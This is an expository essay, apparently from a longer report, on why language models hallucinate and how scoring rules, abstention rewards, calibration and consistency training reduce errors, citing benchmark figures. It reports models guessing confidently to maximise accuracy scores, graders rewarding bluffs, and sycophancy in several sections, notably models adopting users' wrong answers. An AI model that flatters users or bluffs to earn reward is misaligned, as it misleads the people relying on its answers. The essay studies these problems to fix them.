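The best-known version of the argument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. They trace such errors to pretraining, where a model learns to continue text plausibly even if it has seen little or nothing about the fact. Later training is supposed to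 correct this, and most of their argument is about why it doesn't.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep giving false answers because of how researchers score tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, while abstaining scores 0. The gain from guessing is tiny here and much larger when the model has some idea of the answer, but abstaining never has a higher expected score, however unsure the model is.

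Right-or-wrong marking can encourage a model to guess in two ways. If developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, training directly strengthens lucky guesses. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and the version to release, so a version that guesses has an advantage over one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a falsehood.

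This is also why they think adding more hallucination tests would help little. Developers can stop a model from starting every reply with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because the change doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But abstaining more often lowers its score on nearly every test that counts only right answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is an old one from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, its expected score for answering is

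p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise abstain. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
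|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Even a model that followed this rule perfectly would sometimes state falsehoods. With a penalty of 3, it should answer a question on which it is 80% confident, and it will be wrong on one in five such questions. A higher penalty makes these errors rarer, but no finite penalty rules them out. At best, then, the scoring rule can limit false answers to a rate the examiner chooses. That could reach level 3 or 4 of the five levels of success, but it provides no guarantee.

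Human exams often penalize wrong answers, and researchers have used such penalties on language models before. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. The same model may have to guess freely for someone brainstorming and abstain readily for a pharmacist. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model can lose points just because it assumes a different one from the examiner's.

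### What four models did when errors cost points

An experiment in the Nature version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of score changes which model looks better. The researchers gave four leading models of 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions can be calculated from the reported scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

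| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models, but it lowered accuracy for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When scoring included a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check.

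The experiment also suggests which errors abstention can catch. The check finds random errors, where the model would give a different birthday each time, but misses systematic ones, where it gives the same wrong date twice. The check missed about 32% of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but 67% of those from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had left a third of the questions unanswered before the check. It may have been abstaining where its answers varied, which would leave mostly systematic errors.

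When the researchers stated a penalty of 1 in the question, the models improved without the check. GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Neither model had further training between the two conditions, so both already had some ability to recognise doubtful answers but weren't using it by default. This is good evidence for the incentive argument. But the ability was limited. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

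With an open rubric, the check raised scores at every penalty, including zero, and Kalai and colleagues count this as a reason for developers to adopt it. But they changed the procedure at zero. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. This can increase accuracy, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers scores on accuracy tests.

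The experiment tested what different scores favour. It did not involve training a model with new rewards, so it does not show whether training can make use of the results.

### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

One method adds a third reward, for abstaining, to the rewards for right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) applies it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. An abstention gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. In the example below, a right answer gets 1, and eight attempts at a hard question produce two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers.

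| Attempt | Right-or-wrong reward | Difference from average | Three-valued reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

Right-or-wrong rewards discourage the abstentions exactly as much as the false answers. With three rewards, training strengthens the abstentions and weakens the false answers. The method doesn't simply teach the model to refuse, because it discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. If six of eight attempts at an easier question are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is 0.625. The abstention's reward of 0 is below that average, so training discourages it. *TruthRL* reports that under the three-valued reward, abstention rose over training in one group of questions and fell in another.

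Using three rewards can help a model like Model B, which gets no training signal from right-or-wrong rewards on the questions it always fails. If the model abstains once in eight attempts and is wrong in the other seven, the abstention scores 0.875 above average, so training can replace a systematic false answer with a systematic "I don't know". But if all eight attempts are wrong, they all score −1 and training again has nothing to strengthen. Developers would first need another way to get the model to abstain occasionally, such as supervised examples.

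The choice of rewards also sets how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the model does better on average by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold may be sensible for a quiz but is far too low for drug doses. A developer can raise it by making the penalty larger, but the model will then leave more questions unanswered. The developer would also have to choose one penalty for everybody unless the prompt states it.

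### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model answer every question but also require it to state how likely its answer is to be right. The model first writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

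c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

To get the highest reward, the model has to report its confidence honestly. If its answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

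p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and this is largest when q = p. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming certainty would earn 0.20 on average, and reporting 60% earns 0.36.

Damani and colleagues show that a model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. A model that gives a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero therefore receives no reward, even though the squared term is zero.

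The reward is also higher for a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a model is always right on half of the questions and has a 40% chance of being right on the other half. If it reports 70% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is 0.49. If it reports 100% on the first half and 40% on the second, its average reward is 0.58.

Stated confidence has a practical advantage over trained abstention because users can choose the threshold when they use the model. A hospital could hide every answer below 95% confidence, while a student could see them all. But the model still produces the false answers. If the software drops the confidence figure, or the reader ignores it, a guess made with 20% confidence looks the same as a fact.

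The algebra for both methods identifies the behaviour that would earn the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. A model can abstain at the right times, or report the right confidence, only if something in its processing distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signals in models' internal activity. If a model has learned a common misconception, the signal may be missing, in which case the model will be confidently wrong whatever the penalty.

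### Knowing more and answering less

A developer can reduce false answers by making the model know more or by making it answer fewer questions, and common measures don't separate the two. The most widely quoted measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields, which models answer without web search or other tools.

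Its hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it does not give the share of answers that are false. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, it is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it leaves out everything the model got right. The leaderboard's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1. The table shows what happens to these measures when an invented model improves in different ways over 100 questions.

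| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| Knows more | 70 | 28 | 2 | 93% | 42 |
| Abstains more | 45 | 10 | 45 | 18% | 35 |

The model with more knowledge makes 12 fewer false statements than the original, but its hallucination rate is worse. The model that abstains more has a far better rate, even though it answers five fewer questions correctly. A model can also lower its rate by abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly, because those questions then count as not attempted. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

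Something close to this has happened on the real leaderboard. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed, at 1%, but it was not among the leaders in accuracy or net score.

### The AA-Omniscience scores of November 2026

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

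| | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also makes more than four times as many false statements. Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

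Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three for net score, so it cannot have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Most of its advantage in hallucination rate must therefore come from declining to answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the 4.2% as how often Carbon hallucinates on factual questions. That figure is close to Argon's, but the leaderboard lists 11% for Carbon, and neither of Carbon's figures is a share of all questions.

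When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. In October 2026 the company made the set harder by removing questions that had become too easy, and the best score is now 54. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The gains therefore probably don't come from memorising published questions, and they extend to unseen questions of the same kind, which is level 3.

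Google's models are the most encouraging case for the view. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50%. Since Gemini's accuracy was no higher than 57%, it must have answered at least 21% of the questions wrongly. Carbon gets about 5% wrong and about 59% right. The question sets differ somewhat, but Google seems to have removed most of the false answers without losing right ones. It is unclear whether changed rewards did this, since the two models may differ in other ways too.

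GPT-5.5 shows that more knowledge doesn't bring more abstention. Its hallucination rate was 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 57% accuracy, it therefore got about 37% of the questions wrong and left only about 6% unanswered or partly answered. When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on accuracy. Now Anthropic's most accurate model gets about 22% of the questions wrong, and Google's models abstain most readily among the leaders. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's model set a record low hallucination rate of 22% in March 2026, although it was nine points behind the leaders on general capability. Developers seem able to change how often a model guesses fairly independently of its knowledge, as the incentive argument would predict.

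### The error rates that OpenAI reports

OpenAI has reported an even steeper fall for a model it released in October 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives results from an internal OpenAI benchmark of prompts that tend to induce errors. When the models did little reasoning before answering, the error rate fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra. At the highest reasoning setting, it fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, so the older model's rate was about 22%.

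That is a reduction of roughly 70% to 80% in errors, depending on the setting, but the error rates do not represent ordinary use because the prompts are difficult by design. If OpenAI collected the prompts from earlier models' mistakes, the older model would also be at a disadvantage. Help Net Security does not give the share of prompts that each model answered correctly or declined, so the newer model may have made fewer errors because it knew more, declined more often, or both. The older model's errors fell by more than half when it reasoned for longer, which required no new training.

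When OpenAI compared models in 2025 on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, it counted the correct claims in each response as well as the false ones.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

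These models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, incorrect claims per response fell from about 1.1 to 0.3, while correct claims fell by 0.5. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, incorrect claims fell from about 1.0 to 0.6, while correct claims fell by 0.9. The second change therefore removed about two correct claims for every incorrect one. These counts assume that every claim was either correct or incorrect. Measured by the percentage of claims that were incorrect, both changes look like clear improvements.

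The same model can also look good or bad depending on which errors a developer counts. GPT-5.5 had an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but OpenAI described it as noticeably more accurate than its predecessor. bb.lv reports that in conversations where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often, but factual errors in its responses fell by only 3%. OpenAI acknowledged that these conversations were not a representative sample. Both accounts can be true, because AA-Omniscience tests obscure questions without web search, while OpenAI's comparison covers subjects that people had actually asked about.

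### Why developers have not simply changed the rewards

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This argument raises the question of why OpenAI and its competitors still release models that guess.

The reason Kalai and colleagues emphasise is competition on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by ten points with their check, and a company that accepted such a loss when its competitors did not would appear to have released a weaker model. In their example from OpenAI's own products, o4-mini gets slightly more SimpleQA questions right than GPT-5-mini, but only because it answers almost everything, and it is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. When it is told in the question that errors are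 not penalised, GPT-5-mini guesses too and becomes the more accurate model.

This obstacle is getting smaller. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index, as Raschka describes it, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the rate of not hallucinating counts for 5%. If the index uses those percentages as they stand, Carbon loses about 0.9 points to Fable 5.1 through its lower accuracy and gains about 2.9 through its abstentions. Another of the company's composites, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, adds an option to decline to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that originally gave no credit for "I don't know". The company's version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

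Changing the score still leaves developers to decide how heavily to penalize an error. OpenAI's published principles rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. A mistake about what an acronym stands for may waste a minute, while one about the load limit of a lift could kill someone. An open rubric states the penalty in a test, but as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The model would then have to infer the stakes, and a test that always states them gives no evidence that it can.

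Penalties also require a grader that can recognise a wrong answer. This is easy when the question asks for a birthday, but to grade an essay or a legal memo, developers usually rely on another language model. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. When this happens often, training with a penalty may teach a model to bluff more convincingly.

Long answers cause a further difficulty, because a model can also leave out a doubtful detail, hedge it or ask what the user meant, and a reward with three values does not cover these choices. Halluhard found that models which reasoned for longer gave longer and more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong, as The Decoder reports. Scoring each claim separately would avoid treating a page with one error as wholly false. But a model could then earn points by padding its answers with obvious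 claims, so developers would also have to reward it for including what the user needs.

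## The view that consistency can be trained directly

Rewards for abstention and honest confidence address questions a model cannot answer. They matter less for tasks it can do but sometimes fails. Some researchers think developers can train models directly to do such tasks consistently, because if a model already succeeds sometimes, training can make it succeed nearly every time.

In many current failures, the system can do the task but doesn't do it every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so it could do roughly 42% of the tasks, but not reliably. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini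 model completed 19 of the tasks at least once but none all eight times. An Opus model completed six all eight times and another 11 only sometimes.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is a natural target for training, but Milletarì and Kundu warn against treating it as a forecast of what training will achieve. Pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and it neither predicts nor limits what the model will do after training.

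### How reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent

The usual tool is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at a question, normally divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Over many rounds, training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and a model that used to vary between several lines of reasoning comes to use the ones that work more often. This requires no example solutions, but the model must occasionally produce a correct solution itself.

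This signal gets weaker as the model improves. At a success rate of 99%, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no failure, which leaves nothing to compare. So it may be much harder to get from 99% to 99.9% than from 60% to 95%. The signal is also weak for a model that succeeds only 1% of the time, because 92% of its groups contain no success.

### Does training add abilities or only consistency?

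*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a long debate about what this training does. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

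| | Held-out competition problems, 1 attempt | 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues found that training more than doubled a model's success on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, however, the base model did about as well as the trained model early in training and better later in training. They concluded that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not teach it new ones. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.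 By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions solved problems that its base model could not.

The later steps mostly improved performance on the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on those problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-out ones.

One reply is that the base model's extra successes are partly lucky. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved that if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding right answers strengthens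 correct reasoning on average, even though nobody scores the reasoning.

Luck probably does not explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues relied on a small language model to judge the reasoning, though they checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

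Other researchers report that training does add some abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, including on a held-out benchmark, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Pass@k reflects only the net change, so it can stay flat even when a model has gained new abilities.

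The length of training may matter too. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training seemed to have levelled off, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a modest gain in reasoning, alongside a much larger gain from learning the expected answer format. It also examined 29 school mathematics problems that one small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts.

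The evidence from agents is mixed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model. It solved five questions that the base model did not and missed one that the base model solved. A split of five to one could easily be chance, though the researchers take it as evidence of new abilities. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other did not. Single-attempt success on the search questions was about the same for both models, so training did not make the agent noticeably more reliable in this case.

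### The gain in reliability

In the mathematics experiments, single-attempt success rose a great deal, whether or not the models learned anything new. Pass^k must have risen too, at least for small k. On MATH500, the trained model averaged 74.4%, so its pass^3 must have been at least 41%, while the base model's pass^3 cannot have been above its average of 34.5%. Yue and colleagues also found more problems with success rates near 100% after training. Part of this gain comes from better formatting, since base models often format their answers badly, but a user would benefit from that too.

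The gain meets level 3 of the five levels of success because it appears on held-out problems, but it does not show that training has removed the source of the errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes which outputs a model is more likely to produce but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

This kind of training can make a model more reliable at tasks it already completes some of the time, without helping it with tasks it never completes. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on one task from 60% to 95% but leave its success rate on another at 0%.

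| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First task, single attempt | 60% | 95% |
| Second task, single attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Mean success | 30% | 47.5% |
| Mean pass^4 | 6.5% | 40.7% |
| Mean pass@4 | 48.7% | 50.0% |

Pass^4 rises more than sixfold, while pass@4 hardly changes because the model could already do the first task given a few tries. In a hundred attempts at each task, random failures on the first fall from 40 to 5, while systematic failures on the second remain at 100. More training of this kind cannot raise mean success above 50%.

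Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between strategies it already has, but it may do little for a model that lacks the strategy it needs. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows this with models that had first learned, from examples, to reason forwards, backwards or both ways through artificial problems. Reinforcement learning then taught the model with both strategies to choose the right one for each problem. A model with only one strategy barely improved on the problems that needed the other.

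### Training on the chance of repeated success

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average success, so any gain in pass^k is a by-product. Developers could instead reward a group of attempts as a whole. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) already does this for pass@k by training a model to maximise the best result among several attempts, which keeps its attempts varied and helps it solve more problems.

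The pass@k objective is poorly suited to reliability. *RSPO* (2025) derives how much weight training on pass@k gives to a small improvement in a task's success rate p, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Once a model succeeds at a task half the time, its chance of failing ten times in a row is below one in a thousand, so training for pass@10 gives almost no weight to further improvement, even though the model's chance of succeeding ten times in a row is just as low.

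Differentiating p^k in the same way gives the weight for pass^k, which is kp^(k−1). With k = 4 the weights are:

| Current success rate | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.92 | 0.004 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.0005 | 3.43 |

Training for pass^4 would therefore concentrate on tasks the model can nearly always do and have almost no effect on those it rarely manages. That might suit the last stage before release, once the model has learned its tasks by other means, but the model would learn little about the hard tasks if it were trained this way from the beginning.

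### How trained agents recover from mistakes

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning changes an agent's behavior. On four interactive benchmarks, the trained agents beat their base models at every number of attempts tested. The researchers then put a small model, Qwen3-4B, and its trained version into identical situations partway through a task and sampled 16 next actions from each model.

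The trained version chose better actions than the base model in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% of those in a grid game. But when the researchers inserted a mistake in the previous step, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. From these faulty positions, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the games, while the base model completed 22.9% and 38.6%.

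The trained agent was more reliable mostly because it was better at repairing mistakes. Repairs take extra steps, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer steps, the agent's advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed. Better repair also helps little when one wrong action does permanent damage, such as deleting a database. Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix RL, which varies the number of steps the agent may take during training. They report better results across different step limits, with less decline in the quality of individual actions.

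Some variation between runs comes from the instructions rather than the agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to make three smaller agents repeatable by removing randomness from token selection. Pass^3 rose for two of them but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. They then rewrote the tasks for larger models to make the success criteria explicit, using information from the grading scripts. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training can make an agent interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way every time, but that interpretation may not be the one the user intended.

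### Training a model to ignore wording and opinions

General training on instructions does not seem to stop a model's answers from changing with the wording. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such training raised average scores but left models about as sensitive to wording as before. Developers also cannot use one best wording everywhere. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a phrasing that helps with one question may hurt with another.

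Developers can instead penalise the variation itself. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score how well a robot has followed an instruction. Such a model may give the same behaviour different scores when someone rewords the instruction, so a robot that learns from it receives contradictory rewards. Adding a training term that encouraged equal scores for equivalent instructions made a 4-billion-parameter model's scores more stable and more accurate under three kinds of rewording. The training must also reward accuracy, because a model that gave everything the same score would be perfectly stable.

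Consistency training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt. A common cue is the user's opinion, and the tendency to agree with it is called sycophancy. Suppose a model correctly answers "4" when asked for 2 + 2, but answers "5" when the user adds that they think it is 5. Developers record the model's answer to the plain question and fine-tune the model to give that same answer when the opinion is present. They don't need to know the right answer, because the training target is the model's own answer to the plain question.

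*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model. Training the model to resist one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on tasks outside the training set, and from other kinds of cue by an average of 37%.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method on newer models and added a second version, which trains the model's internal activity on the prompt with the opinion to match its activity on the plain prompt, without training on any answers. They drew the training questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested.

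| Model | Before | After training on answers | After training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both versions clearly helped the four Gemma models, but each still chose the user's wrong answer on at least 17% of questions. Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the user's opinion, so perfect consistency would not bring the figure to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, gained about three points from training on answers, and its gain from the other version was within the margin of error. Its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with the first version and 87.8% with the second.

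The source of the target answers matters a lot. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy dropped to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. Training a model on its own newly generated answers avoids this damage.

### The reported fall in ChatGPT's flattery

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn one GPT-4o update because it was too flattering. A relative reduction doesn't measure how often GPT-5 still flatters users, and Digital Trends does not report which training changes produced it. The result therefore shows that a developer can make sycophancy rarer, but not that consistency training does so.

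Two outside evaluations also found improvement. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both evaluations concern vulnerable users, and a model could improve there and still praise a mediocre business plan. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Trends, newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If violations were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would still have about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

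### When a model becomes consistently wrong

The main objection to training for consistency is that it can make a model consistently wrong. Whether it does depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would make the right answer more likely, but rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer would reinforce the wrong one, and accuracy could fall from 40% to zero.

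The consistency training Irpan and colleagues used falls between these cases. It teaches the model to answer a prompt that includes the opinion the same way it answers the plain question, so it shouldn't change how often the model gets plain questions wrong. Gemma 2 27B got about 23% of the plain questions wrong before training on its own answers and 21% afterwards. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) extends the objection from wrong answers to bad behaviour.

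An answer key does not remove the danger completely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that models can stop solving problems they previously solved only rarely. The right answer to such a problem often does not appear in the small group of attempts that training compares, so training does not reinforce it. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training improves performance on easy problems the most, and a model that does learn from hard problems may forget how to solve some of the easy ones.

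Yue and colleagues give some idea of how common such losses are. Their trained model failed to solve four of the 23 competition problems that its base model had solved at least once. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another model lost four of the 23 that its base model had solved and gained one. On the 821 held-out problems, the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 percentage points over 450 training steps, a net loss of about 43 problems. These models are all small by current standards, and large developers may use methods that avoid some of the loss.

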